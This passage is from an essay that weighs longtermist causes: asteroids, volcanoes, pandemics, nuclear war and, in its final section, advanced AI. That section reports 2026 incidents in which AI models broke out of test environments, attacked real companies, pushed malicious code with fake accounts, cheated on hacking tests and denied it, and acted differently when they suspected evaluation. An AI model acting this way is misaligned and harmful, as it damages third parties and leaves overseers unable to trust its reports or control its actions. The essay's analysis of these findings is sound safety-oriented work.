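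| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

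With ten billion people per century, the asteroid survey matches bednets only if the risk per century falls below about 1 in 6,000 after two dangerous centuries, or 1 in 37,000 after ten. The risk would have to fall from 20% by a factor of more than 1,000 in the first case and more than 7,000 in the second.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall. The first is that humanity may grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the improvements we can foresee are too small. For instance, if the world's countries became fully united, each would care about everyone's survival, not only that of its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would make safety at most 20 times as important to them.

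Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk may rise for centuries and then fall exponentially towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that it treats consumption as the source of risk, when most of the worrying risks come from new technology. We can't rely on more research to solve that problem, since safety technologies may bring risks of their own. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

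Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer such disasters in quick succession. But by Ord's estimates, natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligent AI that had killed everyone on Earth. Colonies many light-years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years.

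These replies make a sharp fall in risk look doubtful but do not rule it out. Readers of Thorstad's Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* raised several objections. One pointed out that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable. But they do so partly by studying failures, and nobody will be able to study an extinction. Another argued that, since humanity's past risk must have been low, the surprising claim is that risk is high now. Once we accept that, a return to lower risk is not much more surprising. A third commenter replied that risk might instead drift at random or swing slowly up and down, and either pattern would make a long dangerous period more likely.

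Humanity can have a chance of surviving forever even if risk falls more slowly than exponentially, although Thorstad also wrote that most models require at least an exponential decline. Suppose the risk is 1/4 this century, 1/9 in the next, 1/16 in the one after, and so on, with each denominator the next square number. This risk falls much more slowly than an exponential, but the chance of surviving forever is exactly one half. Risk still has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century within a hundred centuries and keep falling, but it doesn't have to drop suddenly.

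*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that advanced AI might provide lasting safety. Matthew Rendall relies partly on this argument in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. A benign superintelligent AI with no rivals might permanently suppress the other risks, and Rendall thinks space settlement or something nobody has foreseen might also do so. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have made the related argument that advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years or more. Rendall agrees with Thorstad that temporary safety isn't enough, so the 5% or 10% in his essay is the chance of permanent safety.

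If that is right, the argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A 5% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years is worth 5 × 10¹⁵ expected lives. That is 100 times the number required for the original asteroid survey to match bednets, but only about an eighteenth of the number required for further detection to match them. If lasting safety meant only a million years, the 5% chance would be worth 5 × 10¹² expected lives, and even the original survey would fall short of bednets.

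### Uncertainty about how long a benefit lasts

Others may put the chance of lasting safety far below 5%. An earlier draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) explores what follows if we don't know how persistent survival is. In its example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million either on cash transfers to people in extreme poverty or on reducing existential risk. If reducing the risk makes the difference between survival and extinction over the next thousand years, the effect lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event.

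A negative nullifying event is a later catastrophe that would have destroyed civilisation anyway. A positive one creates a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, perhaps because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or aliens arrive. Positive events limit how long even the loss from extinction lasts, because humans might never return but something equally valuable could take their place. If that took a million years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁴ lives at ten billion per century, the same as the restricted estimate.

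Let r now be the yearly rate of nullifying events of both kinds, so that the chance of none in t years is exp(−rt). In Tarsney's steady-state model, humanity stays in the Solar System and its civilisation produces constant value v_e per year. If the project raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years by p, its expected value is about

p × v_e/r

so long as r isn't so small that the Earth becomes uninhabitable first. Tarsney chooses a very low p. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of success by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. For v_e he uses six billion years of healthy life annually, roughly what humanity has today.

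Cash transfers provide about 3,000 years of healthy life per $1 million. The project does more good than that only if r is below 4 in 100 million per year, which Tarsney considers an extremely demanding condition. But the result depends heavily on p. If spending $1 million cut the risk by one in ten billion, and future civilisation were 100 times as valuable as today's, the project would do more good than cash transfers even with r at 2% per year. Work on a more tractable problem can therefore be justified even if its benefit is much less persistent.

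In his second model, humanity starts to settle the stars in a thousand years and expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The project beats the benchmark if r is below 0.000182 per year. The published version uses a tougher benchmark, vitamin A supplements worth 10,000 years of healthy life, which lowers the threshold to 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad replies that settlers would probably fill each planet before moving on. If filling each one takes a thousand years, the threshold is about 0.15% per century.

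Tarsney doesn't think we should settle on a single value of r, because the expected duration of a benefit depends mostly on the lowest rates we take seriously. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that r is 1% per year, which would make the benefit last 100 years on average, and gives the remaining 0.1% to a rate of one in a million per year, which would make it last a million years on average. The expected duration is then about 1,100 years, and about 1,000 of those years come from the possibility they gave 0.1%.

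The same thing happens in the full model. Tarsney assigns a 0.1% chance to interstellar settlement and, if it happens, a 0.1% chance to a rate of one in a million or less. With cautious values for everything else, the project does at least 158 times as much good as cash transfers. If he adds a 1% chance of travel at 80% of the speed of light and a one-in-a-million chance that stars will power vast numbers of digital minds, the multiple rises to over 14 billion. One reviewer thought the chances of such fast travel and of the digital minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers that overconfident, but admits that his own figures are partly subjective.

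He is also uneasy about winning the argument this way. The project's advantage over cash transfers could depend on events with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Someone more hopeful about settlement, stability and the effects of the money might put it at 10⁻⁸ or more. A donor who ignores any chance below one in a billion would choose cash transfers on the first estimate and the project on the second.

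## Which other causes pass: volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, growth, values and space

Few longtermist causes closely resemble asteroid detection. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum names only pandemics, nuclear weapons, bioterrorism, climate change and large volcanoes as comparable. The table shows whether these causes, and several that don't centre on extinction, share the three features of the asteroid case. A "no" means that a cause lacks that feature, which doesn't by itself make it a bad cause.

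| Cause | Exogenous risk | Regular occurrence | Tractable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large eruptions | Yes: people have no effect on them | Yes: about one every 15,000 years, though the record has gaps | Partly: nobody can stop one, but warnings and stored food would save lives |
| Extreme solar storms | Partly: the Sun causes them, but the damage depends on our technology | Partly: tree rings record the storms but not the damage | Yes: grid operators can store spares and act on warnings |
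| Natural pandemics | Partly: farming and travel affect them | Partly: the record is long, but the rate is rising | Yes: vaccines, surveillance and better health systems |
| Nuclear war | No: rivals react to each other | No: only one war has involved nuclear weapons | Partly: arms cuts limit the damage, but governments can reverse them |
| Engineered pandemics | No: attackers can plan around defences | No: there has been no such catastrophe | Partly: many defences against natural disease would help |
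| Climate change | No: people cause it | No: it is a single trend, though physics supports forecasts | Yes: there are many ways to cut emissions |
| Faster economic growth | No: it depends on what people do | Partly: the record covers growth but not its far-future effects | Partly: some policies raise growth, but the lasting benefit is unclear |
| Patient philanthropy | No: it depends on future managers and governments | Partly: investment returns have a long record | Partly: investing is easy, but protecting the money for centuries is not |
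| Space settlement | No: it depends on what people do | No: nobody has settled another world | Not yet: the technology doesn't exist |
| Better values and institutions | No: many groups push in opposite directions | No: moral change has no steady rate | No: nobody knows how to make improvements last |

### Very large eruptions

Volcanoes come closest to the asteroid case. An eruption's magnitude measures the mass of material it throws out, and each step up the scale means ten times as much. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it throws out at least a trillion tonnes. The newer estimate of one super-eruption every 17,000 years comes from *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018).

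Rougier and colleagues began with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. Geologists have missed many of the older ones, so for most sizes they used only the recent period in which the record looked complete. For the largest eruptions they had to use the whole 100,000 years, which contain four known eruptions with magnitudes from 7.5 to 8.5. They suspect that up to about eight more are undiscovered. They then fitted one curve to all the sizes, so that the many smaller eruptions helped them estimate the rate of the largest. Their 95% range for the average time between super-eruptions is 5,200 to 48,000 years, which puts the chance of one in a century between 0.2% and 1.9%.

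Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report for the US government, add evidence from sulphur in polar ice and estimate about 15,000 years between such eruptions. They know of no credible way to prevent one. Sulphur from the eruption would cool the world for up to three years, and they expect failed harvests to kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, though they have little confidence in that range.

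Extinction is much less likely, since people survived super-eruptions about 74,000 and 26,500 years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in its tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe, gave natural hazards other than disease a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Even if super-eruptions accounted for all of that risk, each would have less than a 1% chance of killing everyone.

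The superforecasters may have underrated volcanoes, however. They put the chance that these hazards would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.05%, a tenth of the chance of a super-eruption by then. Either they expected nine in ten super-eruptions to kill fewer than 800 million people, or they had an older, lower estimate of the eruption rate in mind. Baum (2022) also argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that humanity's long survival doesn't show that natural hazards are insignificant today. The volcanologists Cassidy and Mani point out in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions* that, by Ord's estimates, volcanoes pose about 100 times the existential risk of asteroids and comets combined.

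Smaller eruptions may do more harm overall because they are much more common. Rougier and colleagues expect one of magnitude 7 or more every 1,200 years, which is an 8% chance per century. Mani, quoted by the University of Cambridge, puts the chance at one in six based on ice cores, which is above the top of Rougier and colleagues' range (about 14%). *Volcanic winters have happened before*, a Forum post, estimates that volcanic cooling causes an average of 200,000 deaths a year, mostly through events that cool the land by 1 to 4°C. That estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right, a programme that prevented 1% of the deaths for $8 million a year would be as cost-effective as bednets, without counting any benefits to the far future.

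Better monitoring is the most obvious measure. In *Steps toward a satellite-based global volcano monitoring and early warning system*, Poland, Biggs and colleagues (2026) explain that ground instruments are inadequate or missing at many active volcanoes, and propose filling the gaps with a permanent satellite programme. *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards*, from the United Nations' weather agency (WMO), also recommends a common format for alerts and arranging finance in advance. Rougier and colleagues cite an estimate that a global monitoring system would repay its cost at least ten times over. Donors can support such work through the charity that Cassidy and Mani founded and presented in *Introducing: the Global Volcano Risk Alliance charity*.

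Warnings help people leave the area, but most deaths from a super-eruption would come from hunger, often thousands of kilometres away. Monitoring therefore addresses the local danger well but is only a small part of a solution to the global one.

### Solar storms and natural pandemics

*Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* lists solar flares among four risks that could cause a catastrophe much larger than the Covid-19 pandemic. The most famous solar storm, the Carrington event, disrupted telegraphs in 1859. One such storm in about 180 years of magnetic measurements gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 7,000 years for the average gap between storms. Tree rings provide a longer record of rarer and more violent bursts of particles, which leave extra radioactive carbon in the wood. They show about five of these bursts in the past 10,000 years,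 and most researchers attribute them to the Sun.

People lived through all of these bursts, so a solar storm is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. The danger is a long power failure, which has no precedent on a global scale. Grid operators can keep spare transformers and disconnect equipment when satellites detect an approaching storm. These measures are worth taking for people alive today, but their effect on the far future is probably small.

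Natural pandemics have a longer record, but their rate is changing. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, although better science may make them less severe. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a natural disease would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. They gave a 0.0018% chance (about 1 in 56,000) that one would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which counted as extinction in the tournament.

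The remedies for pandemics are much better than those for eruptions. Greaves and Tarsney discuss a proposal to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum standard in the International Health Regulations, which more than half of countries don't meet. Countries could then detect new outbreaks quickly wherever they began. Greaves and Tarsney are convinced that this would do more good than bednets, even counting only the reduction in extinction risk. But natural diseases are so unlikely to kill everyone that most of this reduction probably comes from protection against engineered ones.

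### One remedy for several hazards

A super-eruption, a large asteroid and a nuclear war could all kill most of their victims by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. Stored food, and ways to produce food with little sunlight, would help after any of these disasters.

Suppose a programme to make the food supply more resilient costs $1 billion. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, it has to cut extinction risk by 1 in 400 million to match bednets. Super-eruptions have a 1 in 170 chance of occurring per century. If they were the only danger, the programme would have to lower the chance that such an eruption kills everyone by about 1 in 2.4 million. The superforecasters also gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Including this nuclear risk makes the programme about eight times as valuable, so the required reduction falls to 1 in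 18 million per disaster.

A remedy for several hazards can therefore qualify because of the best-understood one. Someone who distrusts every estimate of the chance of nuclear war can set that chance to zero and still count the remedy's benefit after a volcanic eruption. A government with full granaries might be slightly more willing to risk a war, but the granaries won't change how often volcanoes erupt.

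Combining hazards gives better evidence that a disaster will happen, but not that stored food would save the last survivors. The chance that it would is a guess, like Newberry's figure for the value of an asteroid warning. The near-term benefit is easier to judge. If a super-eruption would kill a billion people, the expected toll is about 5.9 million deaths per century, and the programme is as cost-effective as bednets if it prevents 4% of them.

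### Hazards that people make

Willis and colleagues expect the risks from asteroids and volcanoes to stay constant or fall over the next decade, and the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to rise because of human activity.

Nuclear war has almost no historical record, and Willis and colleagues found estimates of its chance this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. They also warn that leaders' decisions can change the risk rapidly. Measures against nuclear war differ in how much they depend on an enemy's reaction. A missile defence may prompt a rival to build more warheads, which could cancel the benefit. A treaty that cuts arsenals limits the worst possible damage whatever the chance of war, although either side may later withdraw. Shelters and food stores protect people even if diplomacy fails.

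The next table sets the superforecasters' median estimates beside Ord's. His cover any existential catastrophe, including an unrecoverable collapse, and run to 2120.

| Hazard | Kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord's estimate | Ord's estimate divided by the superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disease | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% | 2 |
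| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |

Ord's broader definition and longer period may explain the smaller gaps, but they can hardly explain a factor of 330. Forecasters disagree most about engineered disease, which has no record, as one might expect. But they nearly agree about nuclear war, which also involves an adversary and has almost no record. Given the range that Willis and colleagues found, this agreement may be a coincidence.

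An attacker who designs a disease can look for one that existing vaccines don't stop, so success against natural outbreaks is limited evidence of how well defences would work against a designed one. Discussing the danger may also increase it, whereas astronomers can publish lists of asteroids without making an impact more likely. The tournament's funders worried that questions about disease would spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked them only in the survey after the main tournament.

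Still, many remedies, such as faster vaccine development and better surveillance, should help against most pathogens, whether natural or engineered. The case for pandemic preparedness can therefore rest partly on the record of natural outbreaks, just as the case for a food reserve can rest on the record of eruptions. Natural outbreaks provide no such support for measures that target only deliberate attacks, such as controls on who can order dangerous DNA.

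Climate change fails the first two criteria, but less severely. People cause it, but nobody emits more carbon in order to defeat a carbon tax. It doesn't recur, but physics lets us forecast temperatures fairly well over the next few decades. Willis and colleagues consider warming of 2°C likely, and catastrophic for some regions but not for the whole world. They put the chance of more than 4°C below 1%. There are many proven ways to cut emissions, so the case for action is strong on almost any view. It is much less clear that climate change could end humanity or cause an equally lasting loss.

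### Causes that aren't about preventing a disaster

The first two criteria describe hazards, so they don't fit causes such as economic growth, which aim to make the future better than it would otherwise be. Greaves and Tarsney ask a question that is more useful for these causes. They assume the standard argument for longtermism is sound, and ask which projects would then do more good in the far future than the best near-term spending does now.

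They are not convinced that faster growth qualifies as a longtermist cause. Extra income adds little to welfare beyond a certain point, and the Earth can support only so many people. If welfare eventually levels off, faster growth means reaching the same level sooner. Faster growth might shorten a dangerous period, as Aschenbrenner argues, but it could also bring dangerous technology sooner. Greaves and Tarsney think its overall effect on existential risk is unclear.

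They are much more favourable to patient philanthropy, which means investing money for later donors to spend, as Greaves and MacAskill also propose. Opportunities to do good may get worse as the world gets richer, but investing can still do more good than giving now if the fund grows faster than those opportunities decline. Most donors prefer to give soon, so there is probably too little saving for the future. Greaves and Tarsney think the risk of losing or misusing the money reduces the ideal amount of saving, but not to zero.

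Space settlement also does well in their survey. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so an earlier start would permanently raise the limit on how many people could live. Donors could fund new kinds of propulsion, test bases on the Moon or Mars, or work on laws that make settlement attractive to all countries. Bostrom thinks whether settlement happens matters more than how soon, which would favour work on survival.

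Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about efforts to improve values and institutions. A small push towards lasting democracy instead of lasting totalitarianism could be worth a great deal. But people have been trying to change values and institutions for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, and nothing obvious would make an improvement permanent in the way that extinction is. Any estimate of the benefit is highly subjective, so they suggest discounting it heavily, much as the shrinkage formula discounts a noisy forecast.

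Some of the same work could reduce existential risk indirectly, through better education, wiser institutions or fewer regional conflicts. Greaves and Tarsney find the case for some indirect work highly plausible. But governments already spend heavily on most of these goals for other reasons, so an extra dollar may achieve little. Greaves and Tarsney think long-term forecasting and health systems in poor countries are more neglected.

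They think that most projects with a fairly robust longtermist case reduce risks from new technology. None of these risks are exogenous, so their overall conclusion is almost the reverse of what you would expect from the three criteria.

### A four-part test

In December 2025 the Forum writer who proposed separating acts of nature from acts of humankind also asked why longtermism had not yet produced a promising intervention. The writer required an intervention to be promising, with strong evidence behind it; novel, meaning that someone associated with longtermism first proposed it after MacAskill coined the word in 2017; actionable now or soon; and genuinely longtermist, meaning that people wouldn't already want it for near-term reasons.

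The writer found no cause that met all four criteria. Work on existential risk isn't novel, because Bostrom was writing about it by 2002. Economic growth and moral progress are old goals that already have ample near-term support. Space settlement can wait a century with little loss. Patient philanthropy leaves open what the money is for, and the writer argued that the funds would own an unacceptable share of the world's wealth within 500 years.

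The 500-year limit depends on how fast the money grows. Suppose a fund starts with one part in 500,000 of the world's wealth. If it grows 3% a year faster than everyone else's wealth, it will own a tenth of the total after about 370 years. If it grows only 1% a year faster, this takes about 1,100 years. Managers could also spend the money long before then, so the objection is strongest against funds that never pay out.

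Several commenters rejected the novelty condition. One pointed out that an existing diabetes drug can turn out to be a promising treatment for obesity. Another argued that longtermism can change which familiar project a donor should fund first. For example, someone who would give to global development if only present people mattered might give to pandemic prevention because of future generations. The writer accepted that a new idea would count if it justified doubling the budget for asteroid defence, but replied that all the compelling arguments for doing so came before 2017. The writer also complained that longtermists had advertised an old idea as a new one.

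The complaint may be a fair criticism of how longtermists have promoted their view, but it does not help a donor, since the age of an argument has no effect on how many lives a project saves. The fourth condition, which counts near-term benefits against a project, has a similar problem. The original asteroid survey would have failed both conditions, because Congress funded it decades before the word "longtermism" existed and it would have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. So the four-part test excludes the example that critics find most convincing, even though that example meets the three criteria.

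Unlike the three criteria, the fourth condition does raise the question of whether longtermism changes what anyone should do. Longtermism changes little for volcano monitoring or solar storms if near-term benefits already justify all the useful spending. It matters more where governments spend too little for the sake of people alive today, and where the best project for the far future differs from the best one for the present.

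### Where the criteria fit badly

The three criteria can favour causes with little long-term value. Protecting power grids from solar storms and searching for smaller asteroids both do fairly well on all three, but neither is likely to affect how many people live in the next million years.

The criteria also exclude most of the extinction risk. The superforecasters' median estimates give natural diseases and other natural hazards together about a 0.006% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 1% for all causes, so natural hazards make up about 1/160 of the total. When the tournament's final survey asked how to divide $50 billion between risks that nobody was yet funding, superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear war.

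A project that addresses a larger risk can also be less efficient and still match bednets. On the restricted estimate, $1 billion matches bednets if it removes one part in 17,000 of the extinction risk from natural hazards other than disease, or one part in 300,000 of the risk from nuclear war. Neither volcanologists nor arms negotiators can demonstrate effects that small.

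## Reducing risks from advanced AI, tested against each criterion

Advanced AI ranks highest in most estimates of the risk of human extinction, and it is a very different kind of hazard from an asteroid. In the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, even the superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, about five times their figure for nuclear war and 90 times their figure for natural hazards other than disease. People might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or a small group might use such systems to seize power or build weapons.

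Donors and governments can try to reduce the risks from advanced AI through technical research, regulation or slower development. Much of the research is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The three approaches face different obstacles, so "AI safety" is too broad a cause to judge as a whole.

### Companies and systems that react

Companies build the AI systems that pose the risk, and they respond to rivals, investors and governments. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can make the risks worse.

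Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability in 24, 25 and 27 months. If a campaign persuades only the leader to wait a year, the second company still gets there in 25 months, so the campaign delays the capability by one month. The delay would be even shorter if the second company sped up once it saw a chance to lead, as it might. Persuading all three companies to wait a year would delay the capability by a year.

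The same responsiveness gives governments some control. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter, reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. But companies can sidestep voluntary rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model without AISI's tests, which it had never done before.

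Unlike asteroids, AI systems can also respond to being tested. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

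A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's own audit, which used readings of the models' internal states. The audit found that awareness of being in a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic has not estimated how much this changes the model's behaviour or in which direction.

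Test results could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. A model might behave better when it suspects a test. But when Anthropic recreated a real incident in simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so suspicion of a test seems to have served as an excuse.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the difference came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

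### What the incidents of 2026 can show

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so there is no base rate, but the lack of a catastrophe so far is little reassurance. The reasoning that puts an upper limit of only about 1 in 35 per year on the risk of nuclear war is even less useful here. Applied to the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, it puts an upper limit of about 1 in 1.7 per year on the risk of an AI catastrophe, which rules out almost nothing. It also assumes a constant rate, and the AI systems of 2022 are a poor guide to those of 2026.

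Developers and testers now record lesser failures. During tests of hacking skills in 2026, several models attacked real organisations or people. The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later, fuller assessment, a report by AISI (2026), and CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

| Who disclosed it | Model | What happened |
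|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several models | Escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
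| Anthropic | An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it |

In Anthropic's four cases, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left it connected. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and it found that the attack did no real-world harm.

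The incidents are good evidence that safety checks can miss serious problems. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its first search for incidents also missed one of the four.

The problem isn't limited to one company. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. In the summer, the law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", but AISI's results make a pattern more likely.

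The incidents are much harder to turn into a rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted task in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about one in five. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts, it found no further cases as serious as the seven it already knew about, which makes the rate about one in 69 million. These figures differ by a factor of more than ten million because they count different things. Fewer than 2% of the transcripts in the largest set showed signs of internet access. None of the three is the rate at which AI systems misbehave in general. AISI's figure is also rough, since nine out of 43 is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%.

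Projecting from these incidents to a catastrophe is harder still. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. Many accounts of an AI catastrophe involve all three, so the incidents may not be small versions of such a catastrophe. But a catastrophe might not require any of the three, since a model that recklessly pursues an assigned task could do enormous damage if it had enough ability and access.

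One advantage of studying AI rather than asteroids or wars is that researchers can run the same events again. Anthropic restarted models partway through the recorded incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

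Researchers can run an AI model many times with different inputs, while historians cannot rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis to see how Kennedy would have responded to different evidence. Researchers therefore have better evidence about how current AI models fail than historians have about how wars start. But the longtermist case depends mostly on future models.

### Estimates of the risk

Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires judgement, with all the problems that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The next table compares the tournament's results with three other estimates. These come from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), from Ord, and from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger's estimate is the most recent and was reported in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

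| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | 5–10% (median, depending on the wording) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 | 10% |
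| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |

The gap is wider than it looks because the estimates cover different periods. If each risk is spread evenly over its period, the superforecasters' estimate is about 1 in 20,000 per year and Hubinger's is more than 1 in 100, at least 200 times as high. Neither the superforecasters nor Hubinger would spread the risk evenly, but the comparison shows how little the experts agree. All the estimates except Hubinger's were made before the systems and incidents of 2026.

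Hubinger nevertheless considers current models low-risk, which is consistent because today's models could be safe while their successors are not. When a company rates the risk from a new model, it is mostly assessing present risk, which is easier than assessing future risk but still takes a lot of judgement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls such ratings "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold.

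### Progress in technical research

Technical research has produced some encouraging results on the third criterion, a tractable solution. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a fall of 92% within a few months.

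However, this comparison overstates the improvement, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier that did unusually badly on related tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%. Progress was slower on a harder test, a simulation based on the real incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

Test awareness also makes the 3.1% hard to interpret. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, as it did in AISI's test, and always behaved well when it did, it would have broken the rules in 78% of the remaining scenarios. The low overall rate can't rule this out, although the assumption is extreme, combines two different tests, and fits poorly with Anthropic's simulation, where the models misbehaved only after saying that nothing was real.

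Some of the improvement probably comes from better training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a late stage of training reduced biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. Companies can repeat this training and researchers can check its effect, which isn't possible for most work on nuclear war.

The remedy for the incidents themselves was much simpler. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its new live monitors also reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated.

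Alignment also appears to be difficult even for the richest developers. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). However, the tests did find the problem, and OpenAI acted on them at some cost to itself.

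These results measure misbehaviour in tests, whereas the criterion is about the risk of catastrophe. A 92% fall in sandbox violations might reduce extinction risk by 92%, by 1% or not at all. The methods should carry over if the dangerous systems of the future are much like today's. But if those systems are much better at recognising tests, a falling rate of violations could even be a bad sign.

The Forum writer who separated acts of nature from acts of humankind goes further and imagines that the first human-level AI is perfectly benevolent until researchers' alignment methods make it dangerous. The writer thinks nobody can know how likely this is. The scenario is possible, but alignment training has so far tended to reduce bad behaviour in the systems that people can examine, which is weak evidence that it would do the same in much more capable ones.

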